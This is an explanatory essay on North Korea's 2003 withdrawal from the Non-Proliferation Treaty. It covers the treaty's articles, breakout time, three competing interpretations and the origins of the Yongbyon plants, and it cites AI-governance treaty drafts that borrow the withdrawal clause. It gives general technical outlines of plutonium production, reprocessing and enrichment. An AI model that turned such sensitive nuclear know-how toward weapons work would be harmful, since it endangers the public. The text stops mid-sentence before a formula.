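# North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the question of a right to civilian AI

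## The treaty, the right to peaceful use and the North Korean case in outline

On 10 January 2003 North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), announced that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970, and nearly every state belongs to it. Five members count as nuclear-weapon states, and all the others have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty protects these other members' right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. No other state has left the treaty.

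The government gave its reasons in the *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003). It accused the United States of preparing a nuclear attack and called the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and plants in the treaty's member states, a servant of Washington. The government declared itself free of inspection, but it denied any intention of making nuclear weapons and promised to confine its nuclear work to peaceful purposes such as generating electricity. In New York the same morning, a journalist asked the North Korean ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, why his country was leaving if its programme was peaceful. Pak replied that the withdrawal followed nuclear threats from the United States, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9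 October 2006.

The plutonium in that device came from Yongbyon, a complex north of Pyongyang whose reactors North Korea had long described as civilian. Some therefore hold that the right to peaceful technology let a state assemble most of what a bomb needs and then withdraw from the treaty. Others reply that the treaty worked, since its inspectors found the first discrepancies, and that governments failed to act on what they knew. Judging between these views requires knowing how states make bomb material and what the treaty's members promised.

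### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is usually obtaining the fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosion. The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives this amount as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). The amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction.

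Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside any reactor that burns uranium, because some atoms of the common isotope, uranium-238, absorb a neutron and decay into plutonium-239. Operators extract it by reprocessing, which means cutting up the used fuel, dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. They do this behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Fuel that spends a short time in the reactor yields plutonium well suited to weapons, while the longer stay that makes economic sense for electricity yields a mixture that bomb designers find harder to use.

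North Korea built gas-graphite reactors, which burn natural uranium and use gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. A country can fuel such a reactor without an enrichment plant. Britain opened similar reactors at Calder Hall in the 1950s to make both weapons plutonium and electricity. A light-water reactor, the most common type in the world's power stations, burns enriched uranium and has to shut down for refuelling, which inspectors can easily notice. It also produces plutonium, but is a less convenient source of it for weapons.

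The other route, uranium enrichment, does not need a reactor. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with fast-spinning centrifuges. Suppose for simplicity that the plant loses none of the 7. It must discard about 825 of the other 993 atoms to reach the 4 per cent typical of power-reactor fuel, but only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent, a level suited to weapons. Most of the separation is therefore done by the time the uranium is ordinary fuel, and the same machines, connected differently or run again on their own product, can do the rest.

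Both routes to a bomb use facilities that also have civilian uses. Reactors make electricity, reprocessing recovers plutonium that some countries recycle as fuel, and enrichment provides uranium for power-reactor fuel. A plant's size, layout and operating records can suggest its purpose but seldom prove it. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea built three such facilities at Yongbyon: a fuel factory, a reactor of 5 megawatts electric that started in 1986, and a reprocessing plant named the Radiochemical Laboratory, on which work began around 1987. Together they covered the whole plutonium route except making the bomb itself.

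### What members promise and what they may do

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven short articles. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other states, including North Korea, can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

Under Article II, such a state promises not to build or obtain "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and not to seek or accept help in making them. Article II does not ban plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. It does not even ban all military uses of nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes an arrangement by which a state may take material out of inspection for a purpose such as naval propulsion, as long as none of it goes into weapons.

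As a check, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that places all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities under safeguards, which include accounting, inspections, seals and cameras. According to the glossary, such a comprehensive safeguards agreement aims to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants (for example, uranium targets secretly placed in a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium), and any material or activity that the state has hidden. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had agreements of this type in force that year.

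The treaty also requires a state that joins late to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement with the IAEA by the day it accedes. The agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. North Korea acceded on 12 December 1985, so its agreement was due by June 1987, but it did not take effect until 10 April 1992.

Under Article III, inspectors can measure, compare and report, but they cannot stop anyone. The glossary attributes the deterrent effect to the risk of early detection. The article also requires the IAEA to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties" when it applies safeguards, which ties inspection to the promise in Article IV.

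The promise of a right to peaceful use is unusually strongly worded. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty takes away the "inalienable right" of every party to pursue nuclear research, production and use for peaceful ends, "without discrimination", so long as the party keeps to Articles I and II. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from passing weapons on. A second paragraph of Article IV commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. This was a large part of what states without nuclear weapons got in exchange for giving up the bomb. KCNA (2003), North Korea's state news agency, later reported that the country had joined partly to solve its energy problem and partly to remove the American nuclear threat.

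Article IV does not mention reprocessing or enrichment. The argument that a non-nuclear-weapon state may do both rests on three articles read together. Article II bans only explosive devices, Article III provides for safeguards on material that a state is producing or processing, and Article IV protects "production" for peaceful purposes. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment and the stockpiling of fissile material would not breach Article II if they were part of a peaceful programme under safeguards. American officials have since denied, chiefly in the dispute with Iran, that Article IV confers a specific right to enrich. Denying a specific right does not establish a prohibition, because a state needs no special right to do what no rule forbids. When North and South Korea wanted to exclude reprocessing and enrichment from the peninsula,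 they did so in a separate joint declaration in 1992.

The right to peaceful use depends on purpose and disclosure. It does not cover a reactor that serves a weapons programme, and a state that hides nuclear material breaks Article III whatever it intends to do with the material. But a member that declares a reprocessing plant, admits inspectors and accounts for all its material stays within the treaty, however close the plant brings it to a weapon.

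Article X.1, the withdrawal clause, lets a party leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. The departing state makes the decision itself, though lawyers disagree about how far others may contest it. The clause does not require the state to dismantle facilities, return equipment or give up material. The IAEA notes that comprehensive safeguards agreements remain in force only while the state is party to the treaty, so a valid withdrawal also ends inspections under those agreements.

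North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under the clause on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it lifted the suspension, and by its own count the withdrawal took effect the next day. Whether a state can suspend and resume the notice period in this way is part of the legal dispute over the case.

### Latent capability and breakout time

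A state has a latent nuclear capability if it could make a weapon from the facilities, material and skilled people it holds for stated civilian purposes. The term applies whatever the state's motives. Japan, for example, has separated plutonium and enriched uranium under safeguards for decades without building a bomb. Specialists call it hedging when a government deliberately develops this capability to keep the option of a weapon open. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes hedging as building advanced technical capability under the legal cover of a civilian programme, while avoiding the decision to build a weapon when others would be likely to detect it. A hedging state and one that only wants electricity can look alike from outside for a long time.

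Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to use its latent capability and its possession of the prohibited thing, here a nuclear weapon. (Writers on Iran often count only the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, so published figures are not always comparable.) Breakout time depends mostly on how much of the work the state has already finished. If the state has separated plutonium in storage, it still has to turn it into metal, shape it and assemble the device. If the plutonium is still inside used fuel, the state must first reprocess the fuel, which takes months. If it has only a reactor with fresh fuel, it must run the reactor as well.

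Inspection protects other states only if the alarm leaves them time to respond. Let D be the time inspectors need to notice a violation, R the time governments need to agree on a response and make it work, and B the breakout time. A warning is useful only if D + R is less than B. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, recounts that in 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA provisional figures for detection time, significant quantity, and the probabilities of detection and false alarm. Better inspection can shorten D, but the agency has no control over R, and every reprocessing or enrichment plant that a state lawfully completes shortens B.

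When a state withdraws openly, D falls to zero because the state announces itself, and the outcome depends on whether B is still longer than R. The three months' notice helps only if the state leaves inspectors and seals in place during that period. In January 2003 both were already gone. North Korea still had the used fuel it had unloaded from its reactor in 1994, and a plant that could reprocess it. Its first nuclear test followed three years and nine months later, but that interval is a poor measure of its breakout time, because outsiders cannot date the decision to build a weapon and a state may have a usable device well before it tests one.

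### The case in dates, and why writers on AI cite it

Most of the chronology comes from the IAEA fact sheet. According to the fact sheet, North Korea withdrew from IAEA membership in June 1994, but the agency's country page, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, lists the membership as suspended. North Korea remained a party to the NPT either way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September 1974 | North Korea joins the IAEA. |
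| 12 December 1985 | It accedes to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. |
| 10 April 1992 | Its comprehensive safeguards agreement enters into force; inspections begin soon after and turn up inconsistencies over plutonium. |
| 12 March 1993 | After the IAEA asks for a special inspection (one beyond the routine visits), North Korea gives notice of withdrawal from the NPT. |
| 1 April 1993 | The IAEA's Board of Governors finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers the matter to the UN Security Council. |
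| 11 June 1993 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, one day before it would take effect. |
| 13 June 1994 | It leaves the IAEA, having unloaded its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from checking the fuel's history. |
| 21 October 1994 | The United States and North Korea sign the Agreed Framework: North Korea freezes its gas-graphite reactors and reprocessing plant, and the United States undertakes to arrange light-water reactors. |
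| October–December 2002 | The United States announces that North Korean officials have admitted to an enrichment programme for weapons. The consortium that carries out the Agreed Framework suspends oil deliveries. North Korea ends the freeze, cuts the seals and orders the inspectors out. |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day. |
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's Board again refers the case to the Security Council. |
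| 9 October 2006 | North Korea carries out its first nuclear test. |

Writers on AI governance study this history because their draft treaties borrow from the NPT's withdrawal clause, Article X, which requires three months' notice. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, copies the clause's wording but requires six months' notice. *Article XV* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also copies it but requires twelve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, although the paper misstates the NPT's period as six. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry that a country could join such an agreement, build up an AI chip supply chain as a member and then withdraw.

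## Three readings of what happened

People who agree on the dates draw three different conclusions. Some blame the right to peaceful use (the loophole argument), and others blame the governments that failed to act on what inspectors found (the enforcement argument). North Korea's government says that it left an unequal treaty, as any member may, because the United States threatened it with nuclear weapons and the inspectors sided with the Americans (the sovereignty argument).

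### The loophole argument

This argument is older than the North Korean case. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter published "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1976–77. He worried that a state could stockpile plutonium under inspection, for a stated civilian purpose, until it was only a short step from a weapon. Krepon (2009), in *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, calls the article prescient.

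Soon after North Korea left, two officials also raised the worry that the treaty allowed too much. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed in 2003 that countries confine reprocessing and enrichment to plants under multinational control. In February 2004 President George W. Bush said that North Korea and Iran had exploited a loophole in the treaty. He asked supplier countries to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a working plant. ElBaradei's proposal would have applied to every country, while Bush's would have left existing plants alone.

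In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. A member without nuclear weapons may lawfully separate plutonium or enrich uranium, provided that inspectors can account for the material.
2. Since the material is usually the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, the member can lawfully do most of the work.
3. Inspectors can report a violation, but they have nothing to report while the member keeps to the rules.
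4. When the member withdraws, its safeguards agreement lapses and it keeps its plants, its material and its trained staff.
5. Therefore a state can approach a bomb without breaking the treaty and finish the job after leaving. The fault lies in the right to peaceful use, and stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not cure it.

The premises about the law have good support. Bunn and Rhinelander note in *NPT Withdrawal*, an article for the treaty's 2005 review conference, that the first premise is the usual reading of the treaty. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, gives the clearest statement of what happens after withdrawal. He writes in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018) that a state may withdraw and make weapons in plants that were under safeguards "without violating any international treaty".

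Neither source accepts the whole argument. Bunn and Rhinelander think North Korea pushed its rights "beyond their limits" and exploited technology from countries that may have trusted its promises. They object more to the abuse of the right than to the right itself, and they want the Security Council to deal with withdrawals. Goldschmidt wants safeguards that survive withdrawal, and he too directs most of his criticism at the Council.

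North Korea is also an awkward example because it broke the rules. The IAEA found that its account of its plutonium did not add up. Defenders of the loophole argument can reply that if the government had declared all the plutonium it separated and let inspectors measure it, the IAEA would have had no complaint and the Security Council no case. North Korea could still have left the treaty with the same reactor and reprocessing plant and all its plutonium. On this view it did not need to cheat, and a more patient government would have done better by being honest. The reply is sound as far as the treaty's text goes, but it is about what another state might do rather than what North Korea did. It also doesn't explain why a government that could have held its plutonium openly seems to have preferred to hide some of it.

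### The enforcement argument

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT and the IAEA should be judged by how well they detect violations, because neither has the power to punish violators. Most writers instead judge the NPT by whether new states acquire nuclear weapons. Peh and Park object that this test counts it against the treaty when inspectors expose a cheat, even though members expect inspectors to do so.

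They divide detection into screening, monitoring and verification. Screening means estimating how likely a state is to break its commitments. Like health screening, it is done repeatedly and looks for risk factors. It begins with the state's decision whether to join. Membership brings reputational and procedural burdens, so a refusal is informative. India stayed out, and joining would have obliged it to dismantle its weapons. Later choices add information, such as whether a state accepts the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. Monitoring means collecting data through accounts, cameras and samples to see whether a state's activities match its declarations. In verification, inspectors cross-check the declarations and investigate any discrepancy, for instance by asking to visit another site.

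Governments will take on the burden of punishing violators only if there are few of them, which itself depends on violators being punished. Peh and Park argue that detection can help get enforcement started. It makes punishment easier by identifying the violator and supplying evidence, discourages cheating by making exposure likely, and shows honest members that others are honest too. The information is also more persuasive when a technical body produces it under fixed procedures than when it comes from one government's spies. Their example is Resolution 825 of May 1993, in which the Security Council based its call for North Korean compliance on the finding of the IAEA's Board rather than on American intelligence.

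Peh and Park supply the first three premises of the enforcement argument, and Goldschmidt supplies the fourth and most of the conclusion.

1. One should judge an institution by the task its members gave it. The NPT's members gave the IAEA the task of detecting violations and left punishment to the Security Council and to governments.
2. The IAEA performed that task in North Korea. Within twelve months of the safeguards agreement's entry into force, its inspectors had found the inconsistencies over plutonium and its Board had reported the case to the Security Council.
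3. From April 1993, therefore, governments had an authoritative finding on which to act.
4. The Council took no legally binding action until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a weapon.
5. Therefore the failure belongs to the governments that held the power to enforce. They should repair enforcement and keep the treaty.

According to Goldschmidt, the Council did not adopt a single resolution condemning North Korea in the thirteen years after the first report. Five days after the nuclear test, it imposed an embargo on arms and luxury goods, froze assets and banned some officials from travelling. Goldschmidt considers these sanctions far too mild and far too late. He mainly blames China, which opposed effective measures until 2017. China feared that North Korea might collapse, sending hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border and leaving a unified Korea allied to the United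 States. Goldschmidt accepts that these concerns were legitimate. Bunn and Rhinelander report that in 1993 the other permanent members and most non-permanent members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons. Because China objected, the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors.

Christopher Ford, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation until January 2021, offers a harsher explanation. His *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* argues that China and Russia tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons where it chiefly threatens the United States and its allies. If he is right, the Council did not act because of its members' interests, and better evidence would not have changed that. This would weaken the enforcement argument, whose defenders hope that good detection will lead governments to act.

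Peh and Park concede in turn that American intelligence had noticed suspicious facilities at Yongbyon before North Korea signed its safeguards agreement, and that American satellites spotted camouflaged waste sites there in the autumn of 1992. They argue, however, that satellites could not have established what the IAEA learned from samples. They also concede that the 1994 deal confined inspectors to the frozen plants (all but one at Yongbyon), which kept the IAEA from detecting the uranium enrichment programme that came to light in 2002.

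A case can fail their test, and Iraq does, because inspectors missed a secret weapons programme there before 1991 even though Iraq was a treaty member under safeguards. The claims about screening are harder to test. Peh and Park treat North Korea's refusal to join in the 1970s as a sign of its intentions, and its reluctant accession in 1985 and delay over safeguards as further signs. If staying out and joining both count as informative, it is hard to say what North Korea could have done to show that screening had failed.

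Peh and Park end their analysis in January 2003 because they regard the dispute over the withdrawal as a political question rather than one about how the institutions function. That choice is reasonable for a study of detection. But the loophole argument is largely about what a state may do after it leaves the treaty, so much of it would remain unanswered even if Peh and Park were completely right.

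### The sovereignty argument

North Korea's government set out its case at length when it gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and again when it left in January 2003. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) includes the 1993 statement as an annex. KCNA published the later statement as *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) and issued a much longer report twelve days later. The following summary of the government's argument draws on all three documents.

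1. The treaty is unequal. North Korea accepted it for the sake of nuclear power and relief from the American nuclear threat, never to sacrifice its own security.
2. The United States increased the threat. It kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, resumed the military exercise "Team Spirit" with South Korean forces, and later singled out North Korea as a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also failed to deliver the reactors it had promised in 1994 and stopped the oil deliveries.
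3. The IAEA gave up its impartiality. It demanded entry to military sites on the strength of American intelligence and ignored North Korea's request that it inspect American bases in the South.
4. Article X leaves each member to decide for itself whether events justify withdrawal.
5. Therefore North Korea exercised a legitimate right in self-defence, and the responsibility lies with the United States and the IAEA.

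North Korea called the treaty "unequal and discriminatory" in the years before it joined, according to Peh and Park. Many other governments share this complaint. Ford describes a similar view in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Many of its members think it unjust that the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, and they resist any measure that would lock the other states into the treaty. Ford thinks these members are sincere but mistaken, partly because states without nuclear weapons benefit when their neighbours have none either.

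The charge against the inspectors is partly true. According to the IAEA's report, North Korea refused the visits in January 1993 because the sites were military and because the agency had used information from a third party. The agency did not deny using such information. Its officials replied that North Korea's declarations and the agency's own analysis of North Korean samples had already raised doubts, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. They added that military sites are not exempt from inspection. North Korea also claimed that the United States had fabricated the intelligence. Even if that were true, it would not explain the inconsistencies, which the agency found in material that North Korea itself had presented to inspectors.

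North Korea also feared that if it gave way, more demands would follow. In its 1993 statement, it predicted that the United States would demand to inspect "one military site today and another tomorrow", until all of them were open to an enemy with which it was still formally at war. A government with no bomb to hide could have that fear, but refusing inspections would also help a government that was hiding one, and inspectors who were kept out could not tell which was the case.

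As evidence of an American threat, KCNA cites press reports of March 2002 that the Bush administration had named North Korea among seven possible targets of nuclear attack. Ford answers that North Korea had for decades deterred an invasion by threatening Seoul with conventional, chemical and biological weapons, and that American nuclear weapons left South Korea in the early 1990s. North Korea's statements about that removal are inconsistent. In 1993 it dismissed the announcements of the removal as "trickery", but KCNA's long report lists the same announcements among the events that allowed it to sign its safeguards agreement in 1992. North Korea also expected the nuclear-weapon states to be bound not to threaten other members of the treaty, but no article contains such a promise, and KCNA has to derive one from the treaty's "basic spirit".

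The government has since changed an important part of its case. In both 1993 and 2003 it insisted that its nuclear work was peaceful, though in 2003 it added "at this stage". It offered to prove to the United States, through a separate verification, that it was making no weapons, and KCNA wrote that North Korea would have returned to the treaty had the promised reactors arrived on schedule. In May 2026, during the treaty's review meeting at the United Nations, its envoy Kim Song described his country as a nuclear-armed state whose status its constitution guarantees. AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports him saying that the treaty would not bind it "under any circumstances whatsoever". The earlier statements presented the withdrawal as a response to provocation, which a change in American policy might reverse, but Kim's statement rules that out.

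### Common ground

The three arguments overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Peh and Park accept North Korea's claim that an energy shortage drove its nuclear programme in the 1980s. They and KCNA also agree that the Soviet Union would supply light-water reactors only if North Korea joined the treaty, although Peh and Park mention four reactors and KCNA three. The Soviet Union never delivered any, and KCNA writes that the project ended with a survey of the land.

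All sides also agree that the IAEA could not compel North Korea to do anything, and none claims that the treaty prohibited a reprocessing plant as such. They also recognise a right of withdrawal. Goldschmidt calls it "undisputed", and Ford concedes that a state whose survival was truly at stake might have good reason to use it. Bunn and Rhinelander put the word "right" in quotation marks because they think the Security Council may attach conditions to withdrawal or even block it.

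Accounts differ slightly on the sequence of events. Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea expelled the inspectors soon after announcing its withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* gives a more exact chronology, in which North Korea ordered them out on 27 December 2002 and they left on 31 December, ten days before the announcement.

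The loophole argument and the enforcement argument are compatible up to their final steps. The right to peaceful use may have been too broad, and the Security Council may also have failed to act. The two sides differ over which fault did the damage and which one governments could realistically repair. The sovereignty argument is harder to reconcile with these two, because its defenders think pressure on North Korea caused the withdrawal, whereas Goldschmidt thinks there was far too little pressure.

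### The questions in dispute

Five questions separate the three arguments.

1. *What did the plants at Yongbyon owe to the treaty?* The loophole argument is strongest if membership brought North Korea technology, or protected its plants from outside interference. Bunn and Rhinelander provide evidence against the idea that membership brought technology. Soviet assistance began in the 1950s, the design of the main reactor copied a published British one, and the uranium probably came largely from North Korean mines. If North Korea would have built the same plants outside the treaty, then the right to peaceful use gave it at most a justification for them. A justification might still have mattered, because other governments may hesitate to act against a plant that the treaty allows.

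2. *Did detection come in time?* The answer depends partly on when one starts the clock. Peh and Park can point to the year between the entry into force of the safeguards agreement and the Board's finding. A critic would start in December 1985, when North Korea joined, and count nearly six and a half years before the first inspection under that agreement, with the reactor running for most of them. It also matters how much the inspectors could still see after they raised the alarm. By December 1993 the IAEA's director general was reporting that the limited checks North Korea allowed no longer gave "any meaningful assurance" that its declared plants were serving peaceful purposes.

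3. *What did the 1994 deal achieve?* Bunn and Rhinelander credit it with freezing the plutonium programme for nearly a decade. Peh and Park agree that it delayed the programme, and argue that the inspectors' findings helped to make the deal possible. KCNA maintains that the United States never intended to honour the deal and was waiting for North Korea to collapse. Defenders of the loophole argument can reply that a freeze left the means of making a bomb in North Korea's hands. To weigh these claims one has to estimate how much plutonium North Korea would have separated by 2002 without the freeze, and what it could still do on the day the freeze ended.

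4. *Could anyone have answered the withdrawal?* Goldschmidt and Bunn and Rhinelander believe that the Security Council had the authority and lacked only the will. North Korea denies that anyone could contradict its decision. Even a government with the will faced a forbidding choice. Peh and Park recount that the Clinton administration considered striking the nuclear plants and drew back because of the likely military and economic costs. If the lack of will was particular to that time and place, better diplomacy might have overcome it, and the enforcement argument gains. If the great powers will usually be divided over a case like this, the designers of a treaty should expect it, and a right that is safe only under firm enforcement begins to look like a design fault after all.

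5. *Does one case support a general rule?* Ford lists Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia among the states that have threatened to follow North Korea out of the treaty. Iran's history points to other weaknesses. Peh and Park note that an opposition group, and not the IAEA, revealed its secret sites in 2002, and Goldschmidt complains that the IAEA's Board then took until 2006 to refer the matter to the Security Council. Peh and Park also limit their own conclusion. They expect it to apply best where an impartial technical body has a formal link to an institution that can use coercion, as in the treaty banning chemical weapons. Defenders of the loophole argument have to explain why so many states with the same right to peaceful use have neither built a bomb nor left. Defenders of the enforcement argument have to show that in the next case the Security Council would behave differently.

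## How much of Yongbyon was built with the treaty's help

To see how much the NPT helped North Korea build the plants at Yongbyon, one can first compare the date work began on each plant with the date the country joined the treaty, 12 December 1985. Most of the dates in the table come from the IAEA's fact sheet or from *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994), which reconstructs the programme from published reports and accounts from American officials and IAEA inspectors.

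| Plant | Work began | First ran | State at accession | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT research reactor | 1962–63 | 1965 or 1975 | Running, under safeguards since 1977 | Research |
| Hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) | 1960s or 1970s | By 1975 | In use | Making isotopes |
| Ore-processing and fuel plants | About 1980 | In time to fuel the 5 MWe reactor | Built or nearly so | Fuel for power reactors |
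| 5 MWe gas-graphite reactor | 1979 or 1980 | 1986 | Nearly finished | Electricity |
| 50 MWe gas-graphite reactor | By about 1986 | Never | Barely begun, if at all | Electricity |
| 200 MWe gas-graphite reactor, at nearby Taechon | After the 50 MWe reactor | Never | Probably not begun | Electricity |
| Radiochemical Laboratory | About 1987 | 1989 or 1990 | Not begun | Research, to judge by the name |

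The sources disagree about the start dates of both working reactors. The IAEA dates the start of work on the 5 MWe reactor to 1979 and Albright to 1980, but this difference doesn't matter here. For the research reactor, the gap is ten years. Albright writes that it started up in 1975, while May, Braun and colleagues (2001) write in *Verifying the Agreed Framework*, a study from Stanford University and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that the Soviet Union provided it in 1965. The earlier date is more likely, because North Korea told the IAEA that in 1975 it separated plutonium from this reactor's fuel, which must have spent some time in the reactor first.

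### Soviet training and the research reactor

Soviet specialists began training North Koreans in nuclear matters in the early 1950s, according to May and colleagues. Szalontai and Radchenko's *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on Russian and Hungarian archives, describes the United States and the Soviet Union competing to be generous with nuclear assistance. In December 1953, President Eisenhower launched "Atoms for Peace", a programme of nuclear assistance to friendly countries. The United States signed a nuclear agreement with South Korea in February 1956, and the Soviet Union signed one with North Korea the following month. A further agreement in September 1959 provided for a North Korean research centre, which became Yongbyon.

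The Soviet Union continued this work in the early 1960s even as it came to distrust North Korea, which was siding with China. Soviet diplomats worried that North Korean uranium or know-how might reach the Chinese bomb programme. The Soviet Union still went ahead with the research reactor, which had a power of 2 megawatts (later 4), ran on highly enriched uranium and used ordinary water to slow the neutrons. Under the same deal, it supplied the hot cells in which North Korean scientists separated gram quantities of plutonium in 1975.

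None of this assistance could have come from the NPT, which did not open for signature until 1968. In 1977, North Korea put the research reactor under safeguards, together with a critical assembly, a device that sustains a chain reaction at almost no power. The safeguards agreement covered only those two facilities, so the country could build others without inspectors until it joined the NPT and concluded the broader agreement that the treaty requires.

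The Soviet contribution was a core of trained people and some practice in plutonium chemistry. If a policy of sharing peaceful nuclear technology helped North Korea towards a bomb, it was the one both superpowers adopted in the 1950s for their own reasons, long before anyone drafted Article IV.

### The gas-graphite reactors

North Korea next wanted a nuclear power station. From 1967 it asked the Soviet Union and several East European governments for one, but they refused or evaded the requests until the mid-1980s. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, whom VOA (the US government's international broadcaster) interviewed about the archives, describes the Soviets repeatedly "attempting to avoid giving them such technology". Szalontai and Radchenko mention both Kim Il Sung's unreliability as an ally and Soviet suspicion of his intentions. North Korean officials also hurt their own case. In early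 1976 a deputy premier demanded a power station in a manner his hosts found crude and insulting, and two diplomats falsely claimed that their country already had nuclear-tipped missiles.

North Korea built its own reactor. The IAEA calls the period from 1979 the "indigenous" phase of the programme. The reactor followed the published British design, which uses carbon dioxide as the coolant and encases the fuel in a magnesium alloy. Albright thought North Korea could build such reactors without significant foreign help. It mined its own uranium and produced its own graphite, and it built an ore-processing plant and a fuel factory while the reactor was under construction. Albright mentions one likely import, zirconium for the fuel cladding.

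Szalontai and Radchenko mistakenly class the reactor as an RBMK, the Soviet type that later exploded at Chernobyl. The Yongbyon reactor is cooled by gas, not by water as an RBMK is. The error matters because it implies that the reactor's design was Soviet.

North Korea said that all three gas-graphite reactors were for electricity, and named them by their electrical output. Some evidence supports this claim. The country had been short of energy since 1958, and South Korea, which started building its first nuclear power station in 1971, was pulling ahead. North Korea could hardly have fuelled a light-water reactor in 1979, because it had no enrichment plant and no willing supplier. Szalontai and Radchenko nevertheless think it wanted a military capability as well as a civilian one. They cite repeated North Korean statements that nuclear weapons were desirable, and a 1979 report in which Hungarian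 diplomats concluded that the country secretly planned to make them. As evidence against a military purpose, they note that North Korea built the reactor in the open, though it put many important military facilities underground.

The 50 MWe reactor gives more reason for doubt. An American official told Albright that North Korea started installing generating equipment in it only just before IAEA inspections began, and many analysts believed it would be the main source of plutonium for weapons. Few believed this of the 200 MWe reactor at Taechon, which Albright thought was probably optimised for electricity.

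### The Radiochemical Laboratory

The reprocessing plant is the strongest evidence that the treaty made a difference, because North Korea began building it after joining. The building was 180 metres long and six storeys high. American officials estimated that the finished plant could in theory process up to several hundred tonnes of used fuel a year, probably enough for all three gas-graphite reactors. When the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, saw it in May 1992, the building was about 80 per cent complete and about 40 per cent of the equipment was in place. He said he would have no doubt about calling the finished plant a reprocessing plant.

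North Korea had a civilian argument for reprocessing. The magnesium cladding on fuel from its gas-graphite reactors corrodes in contact with moisture, and the uranium metal inside can catch fire in air, so operators usually reprocess such fuel soon after it leaves the reactor. A government that chose these reactors for civilian reasons would also have wanted a reprocessing plant, so the presence of one is little evidence of motive.

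An inspector told Albright that the layout resembled Eurochemic, a reprocessing plant that ran in Belgium from 1966 until the mid-1970s and whose technology was largely public. Basic knowledge of the chemistry reportedly came from Russia, and perhaps China, many years earlier. *The Washington Post* reported in 1994 that North Korea had obtained stainless steel tanks from Japan. Some of the chemicals and the leaded glass for hot cells probably also came from abroad. North Korean officials told the IAEA in 1992 that they had ordered the missing equipment but had not yet received it. They also said they had gone straight from laboratory experiments to an industrial plant, as they often did in other industries. Some Western officials suspected an undiscovered pilot plant, so the published list of foreign contributions may be incomplete.

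Albright doubted that the imports were essential. He contrasted North Korea, which valued self-reliance and had very little money, with Iraq, which depended heavily on foreign purchases. The known purchases look like ordinary industrial trade, some of it perhaps concealed, and were not a form of treaty cooperation.

### How much plutonium the reactors could make

Engineers rate a power reactor both by the electricity it delivers and by the heat it produces. Plutonium production depends on the heat, because heat measures how many atoms have split. The 5 MWe reactor produced somewhere between 20 and 30 megawatts of heat, and Albright takes the midpoint of 25. He gives this formula for a year's production of weapons-grade plutonium in kilograms:

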